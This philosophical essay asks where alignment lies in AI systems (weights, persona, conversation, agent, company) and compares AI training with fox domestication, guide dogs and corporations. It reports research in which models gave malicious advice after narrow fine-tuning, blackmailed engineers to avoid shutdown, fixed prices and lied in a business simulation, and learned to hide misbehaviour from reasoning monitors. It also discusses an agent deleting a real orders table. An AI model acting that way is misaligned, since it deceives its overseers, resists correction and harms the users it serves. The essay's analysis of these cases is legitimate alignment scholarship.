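Running a language model in a loop may also give the system the minimum agency it needs to count as aligned or misaligned. A single answer about the boiling point of ethanol shows hardly any aims, but an agent that works on one task for ten hours and uses what it learns in several ways seems to have some. Someone could therefore build a misaligned agent from parts that are neither aligned nor misaligned by themselves.

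### The weights as a source of characters

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and others described what chatbots do as role play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a similar idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue it well, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. The developer then trains the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, that training mostly selects one character from a large repertoire and refines it. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as we do to David, even if it is risky to ascribe them to the model.

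The weights are then a disposition to produce characters. Weights that can produce a villain aren't misaligned just for that reason, in the same way that a novelist isn't murderous for writing a convincing murderer. But a developer can have preferences about which character the weights produce by default and how easily a user can get a different one. We can judge the weights against those preferences without supposing that the weights have aims.

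Whether a motivational verdict also applies to the weights depends on whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one extreme, called the "masked shoggoth", the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them, so the Assistant's friendliness is only weak evidence about the model's goals. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the characters in it have agency, so aligning the Assistant would be enough.

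The "router" is an intermediate case. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch to whichever character the user finds most engaging, even if none of the characters has that aim. The weights would then have something like a crude goal, but they might be no more of an agent than a robot vacuum cleaner.

When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. It showed no sign of goals outside the dialogue. They take this as evidence against strong shoggoth views, which hold that the model has its own goals behind the character it plays, though they don't think the evidence settles much.

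The other observation suggests the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across many variants, whereas the model before Assistant training usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences evidently affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. This could be a sign of goals in the weights, or training on one character may have affected how the model writes the others.

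The same uncertainty affects judgments about training methods. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* examines three popular alignment techniques and concludes that what each achieves depends partly on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains.

### The conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a *thread*, a virtual entity tied to a conversation. A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the record of the earlier ones. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers reaches this view by ruling out three other candidates. The weights are only numbers and compute nothing. A particular machine serves many users, and a conversation can move from one machine to another. A single model running across several machines is a better candidate, but a company can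 switch models halfway through a conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to.

Chalmers ascribes *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires* to threads, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires. He doesn't claim that they have real ones. He accepts that quasi-states are easy to have, and says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too. A verdict based on quasi-desires therefore requires very little agency.

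The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anyone is there throughout a conversation. As *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts, he points out that ten replies may come from ten data centres, with only a transcript to connect them. A patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment doesn't have one doctor throughout just because each new one reads the notes. The essay replies that the cases differ because the transcript is everything the model sees. For a fair comparison, each new doctor would need the previous one's exact brain and whole history of experience. The essay also uses Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which runs on many machines without anyone concluding that there is no cart.

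Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, disagree with Birch about where the character is. They think it emerges between the model and the user, as each predicts what the other will do, rather than inside any model. They contrast this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. We could predict the game by ascribing wishes to the queen, but it is simpler to ascribe them to Roberta, so the queen has no mind of her own. They argue that we predict a chat less well if we don't ascribe mental states to the character, and on a view like Dennett's this is enough for the character to have them. They don't claim to show that Dennett's view is correct.

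If Keeling and Street are right that users help to make the characters they talk to, a user who coaxes an assistant into playing a tyrant is partly responsible for the tyrant's aims. The character may match the user's wishes and conflict with the developer's, so a verdict on whether it is aligned has to specify with which principal.

A verdict on a thread can be true but of little use for fixing the agent. If a coding agent deletes a table, the engineer wants to know what it will do in the next job, which is a different thread. Congdon adds that an instruction to act as a villain can instantly reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. It is therefore hard to infer a model's character from one conversation, but this doesn't show that the thread had no aims while it lasted.

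### The agent as a whole

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model, attribute beliefs and desires to the agent as a whole. What they call a *language agent* combines a language model with files that list the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. They compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex because it does most of the thinking. But a sentence in a file works as a desire only because the scaffold, the program that connects the model to the files, consults it whenever the agent forms a plan.

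Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents are easier to align than earlier systems. Unlike the boat-racing program, a language agent could have been told to try to win the race, and would have understood the instruction. People can also read its files to see what its goals are. They estimate that language agents could reduce the probability of a catastrophe caused by losing control of advanced AI from about 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more modest assumptions. For this purpose, they call a system fully aligned if it has an acceptably low probability of seeking power, so an agent that cheated its customers but never sought power would count as fully aligned.

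Their argument depends on the agent being driven by its written goal. They consider the objection that an advanced model might have its own goals and slip them into the agent's plans, and they reply that the model has no reason to mislead because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent. They add that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so the model would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

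The first part of this answer is out of date, because scaffolds for coding agents usually give the model a list of its tools, and developers train models for this kind of work. The second part is better, but it works only if someone reads the files. A plan can also be harmful without being long-term or secret. A model with a bad character could read "serve the customers well" and propose something reckless in a single step. So we can learn the agent's task from its files, but not everything about how the agent will carry it out.

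### Whether an aligned model could drive a misaligned agent

On one strict proposal, a model is aligned only if it could never serve as the thinking part of a misaligned agent. Write $A(w, s)$ for the agent that results from combining weights $w$ with scaffold $s$. The proposal is then

$$w \text{ is aligned} \iff A(w, s) \text{ is not misaligned for any } s.$$

No useful model is likely to pass this test. A fraudster's scaffold could use one call to get a polite payment reminder from a model and a separate call to get a program that sends letters, then use both to collect debts that don't exist. Each request is innocent, and the model has no information about how the results will be combined. To rule this out, it would have to refuse to write reminders for honest businesses too.

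A model can also pass the test merely because it is incapable. One that produces only gibberish can't drive any agent, so it counts as aligned. The proposal therefore measures something closer to security, which depends partly on what a system is unable to do.

We can improve the test by asking where the bad aim comes from. The weights are at fault if they introduce a bad aim that neither the scaffold nor the user supplied. A model that started adding hidden charges to an honest shop's invoices would be at fault, but the fraudster's model isn't, because the fraud comes from the fraudster. This version still covers many scaffolds, but we no longer blame a model for someone else's hidden purpose.

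### Emergent misalignment

Some models introduce bad aims, or at least bad advice, that nobody asked for. In 2025, Jan Betley and others *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for code, with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

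Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They tested each model on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers did not have this effect.

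The rate of harmful answers varies with the model and the training data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. In their own experiments with mixed data, the model became misaligned only when bad answers made up at least 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

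To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then *steered* the model with each one, adding the feature to the model's activity and checking its answers. Ten features had an especially strong effect. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, and it rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the test.

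*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The paper traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* also describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

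The following experiments help to show which layer is at fault.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on flawed code | Misaligned answers on unrelated questions |
| Fine-tune on flawed code that the user asked for | No broad misalignment |
| Add the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, with no change to the weights |
| Subtract the feature from a misaligned model | Fewer misaligned answers |
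| Fine-tune a misaligned model on sound code for 35 steps | 0.1% misaligned answers |

The bad answers come from a change in which character the model's weights tend to produce. Fine-tuning changed the weights in this way, but steering shows that the original weights could already produce the villain. Neither the scaffold nor a single conversation explains the answers, because they appear in ordinary chats and across unrelated conversations.

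The result from training on flawed code that users asked for supports this. Marks and colleagues explain that writing flawed code on request fits a helpful character, while slipping it in unasked suggests a malicious one. The code is nearly the same in both cases, but the examples imply different things about who wrote it. So the persona has the bad aims, if anything does, and the fault in the weights is that they make this persona the default. A developer who wants to repair the model has to retrain the weights, even if the verdict about motives applies to the persona.

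It is less clear that the persona has bad aims. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm and satire. A sarcastic character who recommends robbing a bank may not want anyone to do it, though the advice is just as harmful to a reader who follows it. Wang and colleagues also found that different training sets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. The term "emergent misalignment" therefore covers several characters, and only some of them seem malicious.

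### The same weights in a chat and in an agent

A verdict based only on chat questions can be too favourable, because such questions can miss faults that appear in other settings. Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions, but it showed more deception in other tests and was more inclined to sabotage oversight.

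*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise the profit of a business it ran, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. These results show how the models acted when they had a role and something to gain, but not whether they would have recommended blackmail or price-fixing to a user who asked for advice.

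A direct comparison would test the same weights on the same dilemma in two settings. In the chat version, a researcher describes the situation and asks the model what it would do. In the agent version, the model has the tools and has to act. Suppose the model's answer includes asking permission in 95% of chats, but it requests permission in only 60% of jobs (these numbers are invented). The weights are the same, so the gap comes from the setting. The researcher would still have to find out whether the chat answers describe the model's behavior inaccurately or the scaffold loses the model's instructions.

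Part of any such gap is simple arithmetic. If a model has a chance $p$ of doing something forbidden at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, a single reply goes wrong one time in a thousand, but a job of 500 steps goes wrong 39% of the time. The model could have the same disposition in both settings, but someone who compared only the share of failed chats with the share of failed jobs might wrongly conclude that the scaffold had given it worse aims. Comparing failures per step would be fairer, though the engineer cares about whole jobs.

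### A careless scaffold and a broad permission

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to free up space on its server. An engineer at the shop warns the agent at the start that one table looks like old test data but holds real orders. The scaffold keeps only the most recent text from a long job, so after three hours it drops her warning. The company that sells the product has given the agent full access to the server, because customers disliked approving each step. The agent finds the table, sees "test" in its name and deletes it. A careful contractor who had read only the text the model still had might well have done the same.

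| Candidate | Behavioural verdict | Motivational verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Aligned, since they produce a helpful character | None, unless they have goals of their own |
| Persona | Aligned, since it acts sensibly on what it reads | Aligned |
| Conversation | Misaligned in this job | Aligned but mistaken |
| Agent | Misaligned | Aligned but mistaken |
| Product | Misaligned with the shop | None, unless we count the company as a group agent |

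The motivational verdict on the agent is harder if the scaffold drops an instruction rather than a fact like the warning about the table. Suppose the engineer had told the agent not to delete anything until she had checked it, and the scaffold dropped that. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, the agent wants the goals recorded in its files, and the files now leave out something the engineer cares about. The agent is therefore misaligned in one way, because it lacks an aim that it ought to have and could have had. The persona that does the agent's thinking is still aligned, because it would have respected her wish if it had seen it.

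One could reply that the agent still has the general aim of doing what the engineer wants and has only lost track of what that is, in which case Paul Christiano's definition would count it as aligned. This reply works only if the general aim remains somewhere in the agent, in its files or its persona, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose only lasting aim is to free up space.

To decide what to repair, the engineer can imagine changing one layer at a time. A scaffold that kept her warning would have saved the orders, and so would a rule that she must approve deletions. Different weights might also have saved them, if they produced a character that looked for recent orders before deleting anything. No single layer is responsible for the failure, unlike in emergent misalignment, where the bad answers appear without any scaffold. The approval rule is probably the best repair, because it would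 also catch mistakes unrelated to lost warnings. The model's developer could truthfully say that its model is aligned, even though the shop lost its orders.

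## Domesticated animals as a comparison

Domestic animals are a useful test of how alignment relates to agency because few people doubt that a dog wants things, whereas people dispute whether anything in a coding agent has aims. Domestic animals are agents to a middling degree (Tomasello puts mammals such as squirrels on the second of his four levels), and people have bred them for human purposes for thousands of years. Owners judge them by degree, calling a horse fairly tame, a puppy half trained or a dog completely reliable with children. On the proportional view, even the most reliable dog could be only moderately aligned with its owner, because it is only moderately an agent. On the two-part view, it could be as well aligned as any person, at least on the matters it has aims about.

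### The Siberian fox experiment

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk. He wanted to find out whether selecting for friendliness alone would also produce the floppy ears, patchy coats and other physical traits common in domestic animals. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the method. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Researchers tested each pup every month from the age of one month, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. They did this once in a cage and once in an enclosure, where the pup could approach either the person or other pups. At seven or eight months, they put each fox in a class:

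- Class III foxes fled from people or bit them.
- Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", sought people out, whimpered for attention and licked them.

The researchers bred only the tamest foxes, typically no more than 4–5% of the males and about 20% of the females in the years before 1999. They didn't train the foxes and allowed most of them only brief contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding. They also swapped newborns and transplanted embryos between mothers that reacted differently to people. From such studies, they estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions.

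The researchers added the elite class in the sixth generation, when some foxes were too friendly for the existing scale. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, an insider's account of the experiment, puts the elite at 2% of that generation. Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* gives 10% for the seventh. The later figures come from Trut.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
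|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 7th | 10% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th (1999) | 70–80% |

These figures are shares of a population, so the 18% for the tenth generation doesn't mean that any fox was 18% tame. The classes describe how tame each fox is. A Class III fox resists its handler, a Class II fox is indifferent, and a Class I fox is friendly.

### The dispute over the foxes' origins

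*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) points out that Belyaev's foxes descended from farmed foxes on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept them since the 1880s. Popular accounts often describe his foxes as wild and say he turned them into something like dogs within ten generations. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the island's fur industry, holding a fox in his arms. In 1928, he supplied 65 pairs of foxes to start the Russian industry.

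Lord and colleagues also question the *domestication syndrome*, the set of physical traits that supposedly comes with tameness. They say a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appears or spreads quickly when selection for tameness begins, is more common in the selected population, and is more common in the tamer animals within that population. They found no species that met all three conditions. White patches, for example, occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones. But the Canadian farms already had foxes with white patches, and no study had shown that foxes with patches were tamer. Both populations descended from few animals, so chance alone could explain even large genetic differences between them.

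Trut disputes the argument, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, but she accepts that fewer than 10% of fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some points about the foxes' origins but calls the three conditions too restrictive. *Straw Foxes* (Zeder, 2020) also criticizes the evaluation.

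Ears and coats have little bearing on alignment, and Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherited differences in social behaviour. The foxes' origins also matter because selection may mostly have spread a friendliness that some foxes already had. When Belyaev tried the same selection with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and the experiment stopped. Marks and colleagues similarly claim that training a language model mostly selects a character the model can already produce. If both claims are right, selection works well only when a suitable trait or character is already present.

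Lord and colleagues also note that the selected foxes' brains did not get smaller. This is weak evidence that the foxes became friendlier without becoming less capable agents, as we would expect if agency and match can vary separately.

### Tameness, training and cooperation

An elite fox is tame but untrained. *Tameness*, as the breeders selected for it, is an inherited disposition to accept or seek human company. *Training* produces learned behaviour, such as sitting on command. *Cooperation* requires the animal and the person to want the same result and adjust to each other to get it.

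An animal can have one of these without the others. Trut reports that tame pups snarled at one another as they competed for their handler's attention. They wanted the handler's company, which isn't the same as wanting what the handler wants, and they would probably have welcomed an intruder too. A circus lion may jump through a hoop on cue and still attack its trainer. A dog that fetches the newspaper for a biscuit is trained and probably tame, but it may want only the biscuit, like the bookkeeper who keeps honest accounts because an auditor comes every spring.

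A sheepdog that goes back for a straggler the shepherd hasn't noticed is closer to cooperating than one that only follows the whistle, because it is trying to gather the whole flock. Tomasello reserves joint goals for humans, so on his account even this dog doesn't cooperate in the fullest sense, although it wants the same result as the shepherd.

### A guide dog that refuses a command

Guide dogs are trained to disobey commands that would put their handler in danger, which trainers call *intelligent disobedience*. If a blind woman at a kerb tells her dog to go forward when an electric car she can't hear is approaching, the dog stays where it is. Because she wants to cross the road safely, this dog is better aligned with her than a perfectly obedient one would be.

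Tameness doesn't explain the refusal, since an elite fox in a harness might be just as friendly and still lead her into the road. Training could fully explain it, because the dog may have learned to stop when it sees a moving car, whatever she says. That would be enough for alignment under a behavioural definition. Under a motivational definition, we also need to know what the dog is trying to do.

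Guide dogs also learn to steer people around branches that a dog could easily walk under, so self-protection doesn't explain everything they do. A learned habit could still explain the steering, so better evidence would come from a danger that the dog never met in training. If it blocked its handler's path, pulled her back when that failed, and relaxed once she was safe, the aim of keeping her safe would predict its behaviour better than a list of habits. Like the sheepdog, though, it may not be thinking about what she wants, so it might still not meet Paul Christiano's definition of alignment.

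So neither tameness nor training is enough for motivational alignment, although both can help produce it. Cooperation is enough, but only on matters the shared aim covers. The same dog could be fully aligned with the woman about traffic and badly misaligned about a sandwich on the pavement. This fits the two-part view better than the proportional view. It would be odd to call the dog only half aligned about traffic because it can't plan next week's journeys.

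The dog's permission to disobey is also narrow: it may refuse to move, but it may not take its handler somewhere else. An engineer could similarly let a coding agent stop and ask before deleting a table, without letting it choose a different job. The engineer would have to count both the unsafe commands the agent obeyed and the safe ones it refused, because an agent that refused every command would never obey an unsafe one.

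### Breeding and AI training

Paul Christiano compared AI training with animal breeding in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophically misaligned. Yudkowsky had argued partly from the mismatch between what evolution selected for and what humans want. Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, as breeders do. He thinks that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would plausibly stay that way across the present range of human abilities, and that with careful breeders the method might keep working far beyond it.

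This is compatible with his earlier point that we can't infer a system's motives from its training objective. Breeders can often get the temperament they want even if their selection rule doesn't guarantee it.

The foxes give Christiano some support, because their friendliness extended beyond the test the breeders used. Trut reports that pups raised in homes or the laboratory formed deep bonds with people. Several foxes escaped from the farm for days, and all came back. Their return is weaker evidence of friendliness, since Trut thinks they probably couldn't have survived in the wild.

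In *The New Breed* (2021), robot ethicist Kate Darling argues that we should compare robots with animals rather than people, because we have long used animals for work, war and company without expecting them to replace us. The comparison also suggests how to handle responsibility. The law can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite the owner didn't choose. We can do this without deciding whether the dog was misaligned, so Darling's comparison is more useful for assigning responsibility than for judging aims.

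### Alignment that depends on human help

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when natural selection would favour AI systems that help people. Each copy of a system either devotes a share $c$ of its resources to serving humans, which counts as aligned, or uses all of them to multiply. Copies with the same inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a *lineage*. In each generation, a failure hits the whole lineage with probability $p$, after which its copies need restoring.

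Humans restore an aligned copy with probability $s$ and any other copy with probability $1-s$. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, and $h$ is its own capacity to do so divided by the humans' capacity. Helping humans slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but it works as insurance against failures. If humans offer no other reward and $s$ is above one half, selection favours the aligned share

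$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+h}{2s-1},$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if the formula gives something outside that range.

Suppose failures have a 2% probability, helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, and humans never restore the wrong copies. The formula then becomes $f = 0.2 - 0.98h$. A lineage that can't restore itself is aligned in 20% of its actions, and this share falls to zero once $h$ reaches about 0.20. So a lineage with only a fifth of the humans' capacity for restoration has no evolutionary incentive to help them. Even if the lineage can't restore itself, $f$ is above zero only when the accuracy of human restoration, $s$, is above about 0.86.

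Alignment therefore persists only while the lineage depends on human restoration and humans direct it accurately. However, if humans also reward aligned copies in normal times, and the reward makes up for what they lose by helping, selection favours full alignment even in a self-sufficient lineage. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities are hard to estimate.

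In this model, a lineage that becomes more self-sufficient often becomes less aligned. This is consistent with the two-part view, which allows agency and alignment to be correlated in practice. Lo and Zhao also define alignment by behaviour, so their aligned copies may be more like the dog that works for biscuits than the dog that cooperates.

Lo and Zhao don't present their model as one of domestication. They cite Richard Wrangham's *The Goodness Paradox*, which argues that humans domesticated themselves, but only in connection with how enforcement supports cooperation. The closest they come is an epigraph from Samuel Butler that puts humans in the position of livestock. Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on "the lower animals".

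This is less reassuring than Butler intended, since people depend on hens and still keep many of them in terrible conditions. The model suggests why dependence isn't enough to ensure good treatment. Humans in the model can give more help to the systems that treat them well, but hens can't choose which farmers get their eggs.

### Where the comparison fails

A fox with the wrong aims can bite someone, but it can't make a long-term plan to get around its keepers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether selection would work on systems that can make such plans. Christiano's claim is about animals at least as intelligent as humans, and no breeding experiment has tested it.

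Breeding is also slow. The foxes reproduced once a year, and 30 to 35 generations took 40 years. Lo and Zhao put an AI generation at three months to a year, so 35 generations would take about 9 to 35 years. AI generations therefore aren't always much shorter than fox generations. But developers can change a model far more in one generation than breeders can change a fox, so they may have less time to notice a problem.

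A pup doesn't know that its reaction to a hand will decide whether it breeds, whereas an AI system may understand how people are evaluating it. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

However, a false appearance of compliance can spread even if no system understands the selection process. In another part of the model, humans restrict copies they judge to be unaligned, and they misjudge 10% of cases. Really complying reduces a copy's growth by 10%, and merely appearing to comply reduces it by 15%. If the restriction cuts growth by 30%, copies that really comply grow fastest. If it cuts growth by 90%, copies that merely appear to comply grow faster, because those that really comply are sometimes restricted by mistake.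 Fox breeders could have had a similar problem with a fox that was calm only when a hand entered its cage, which is one reason to test pups in an open enclosure too.

Animals also have a welfare of their own, which can be poor even when they suit their keepers very well, as the foxes did. Most of the foxes spent their lives in cages, and for years the project paid most of its expenses by selling the pelts of foxes it had culled.

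Breeding can make an animal suit its conditions without improving those conditions. Trut mentions selling foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders, whom animal-rights groups had pressed to develop animals that don't suffer stress in captivity. The tame foxes probably did suffer less. After 12 generations, their blood levels of stress hormones were slightly more than half those of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations they had halved again. But a calm fox in a small cage may still have a poor life, so we need to judge an animal's welfare separately from how well it serves its owner. AI systems would need a similar standard if things can go well or badly for them.

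## Corporations and groups of AI systems

Few people doubt that a dog wants things, but many doubt that a company does, even though a company can plan further ahead and change far more of the world. If companies do have aims, those aims could conflict with what their customers want even when all their employees mean well, and the same could be true of a group of AI systems.

### How a group can disagree with its members

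In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. A problem about voting is central to their account. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release a new coding agent. They agree that the company should release it if and only if it is both safe and useful.

| | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Should we release it? |
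|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each manager's are consistent. Most managers think the agent is safe and most think it is useful, yet most oppose releasing it.

If the company voted on the first two questions and worked out the third from the results, it would release the agent against the wishes of two of its three managers. If it voted only on the release, it would hold the agent back. To be consistent, it would then have to deny that the agent is safe or that it is useful, although most managers accept each claim. So if the company answers all three questions consistently, it must hold at least one view that most of its managers reject. It could avoid this by taking no view on one of the questions, but companies often have to give reasons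 for what they do.

With a third condition, the company can hold a view that none of its managers shares. Suppose the agent must also be legal, and each of the three managers rejects a different condition. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, and the company releases an agent that all three managers wanted to hold back. This can't happen with two conditions and an odd number of managers. If every manager opposed the release, each would reject at least one condition, so a majority would reject one of the two.

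We therefore can't always find out a company's position on a question by asking its managers about that question alone. We also need to know what they think about related questions and how the company combines their answers.

### Whether companies really have aims

The managers' votes concern what is true and what to do on one occasion, so they don't yet show that the company has lasting aims. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A company could meet these conditions through its accounts, its targets and the staff who carry out its decisions. List suggests that we can think of such groups as AI systems with social instead of electronic hardware.

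A sceptic can say that talk of a company's aims is only shorthand, and that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" means that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this. List replies that economists and political scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states by treating them as agents, and that these explanations need the group's aims. He thinks we have provisional reason to believe in whatever our best explanations need, just as we believe in gravity. The vote with three conditions also counts against the sceptic's view, since the company decides on a release that no manager favours.

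But the sceptic can point out that the vote involves only three people and a rule. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with Tomasello's work on how individuals coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. List and Pettit accept that what the members think and do, under the group's rules, determines what the group thinks and does. They deny only that we can match each of the group's views to the members' views on the same question.

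This reply shows that a company's position can differ from its managers' positions, and a customer will usually care more about the company's. It doesn't prove that a company has aims in the same sense as a person. For Dennett, a company has aims if ascribing them helps us predict its behaviour. List, by contrast, treats successful prediction as good evidence that something is an agent, but not as what makes it one.

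### Crowds, markets, committees and firms

List doesn't count every collection of people as an agent. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent explains nothing about them. Workers on strike share an aim and coordinate their actions, but he still attributes agency to the individual workers rather than the group. He also accepts that agents vary greatly in sophistication, which allows for degrees of group agency.

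The table compares four groups by whether they have aims of their own, whether they can use the same information for different aims, and whether their behaviour persists when their members change.

| Group | Aims of its own | Same information, different aims | Persists when members change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd leaving a stadium | No | No | No |
| Market for wheat | Borderline | No | Yes |
| Committee that approves spending | Yes, on spending | A little | Yes, if its rules stay the same |
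| Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The market resembles the thermostat. Prices rise when buyers want more wheat than there is for sale and fall when they want less, so the market tends towards a balance. We can predict this almost as well from the mechanism as by ascribing a goal to the market. Traders use prices for many different purposes, but those are not purposes of the market itself.

A spending committee can keep the same standards for decades, but other people have to carry out its decisions. A firm can do more with what it knows. If it learns that customers are leaving, it can cut prices, improve its product or buy a competitor.

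A group of agents isn't always a better agent than its members. Three managers can each rank three plans consistently, yet their majority votes can form a cycle, like the one among coding agents ranked in three respects. The firm's preferences are then less coherent than any manager's. Disagreement alone doesn't cause this. List thinks a group can be an agent despite deep conflicts among its members, as long as we need its aims to explain what it does.

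### A company whose staff mean well

Suppose a phone company rewards its sales staff for new contracts, its call-centre staff for keeping calls short and its billing staff for paying few refunds. The staff all want customers to get a fair deal. But when a customer complains about a wrong charge, each department sends her to another until she gives up. Nobody intended this, and everyone assumed that someone else would help her.

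If we replaced the staff with equally kind people and they soon treated customers the same way, the cause would be the company's targets and not anyone's character. That wouldn't yet show that the company *aims* to keep the money, since a broken thermostat also behaves the same way when it gets a new owner.

A better test is to stop the company from using its usual method and see how it responds. Suppose a regulator requires it to answer every complaint within a week. If wrong charges then fall, the old system was probably an accident. If the company instead introduces a 12-page refund form and later moves its complaints office abroad, the aim of protecting revenue predicts its behaviour better than the old targets do. In that case, the company would be misaligned with its customers even though its staff are not.

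A group can also be misaligned because it lacks an aim. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures. The company presumably didn't want its ferry to sink, but like the bookkeeper who doesn't care whether her accounts are accurate, it lacked an aim it ought to have had. It could have acquired this aim by adopting better procedures. We can say this even if every employee would have been horrified by an accident.

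Despite a long legal aftermath, no one was held as responsible as seemed appropriate. List argues that we should sometimes hold the company itself responsible, for instance by taking its assets or restricting its permission to operate. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) limits this to groups that are *moral* agents, a stricter requirement than having aims. So a company could be misaligned without being a suitable target for blame. Individuals can also be responsible for what a group does if they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the organisation. The manager who set the phone company's targets may therefore be partly responsible, even though she wanted customers to get a fair deal.

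A group can also behave better than its members would alone. For example, two bookkeepers may both be willing to steal from their employer, but every payment needs two signatures and neither trusts the other enough to suggest a theft. Their accounts department therefore handles money honestly, which makes it aligned with the employer under a behavioural definition. Under a motivational definition, it is aligned only if its rules give it an aim of its own, and a department of two people may be too simple for that.

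To judge the phone company's alignment, we also have to name its principal. The obvious candidates are the shareholders, who own the company and usually elect its directors. The company may serve them very well while overcharging its customers. LaCroix allows principals to include the people a system affects as well as those it acts for, which would bring in the customers.

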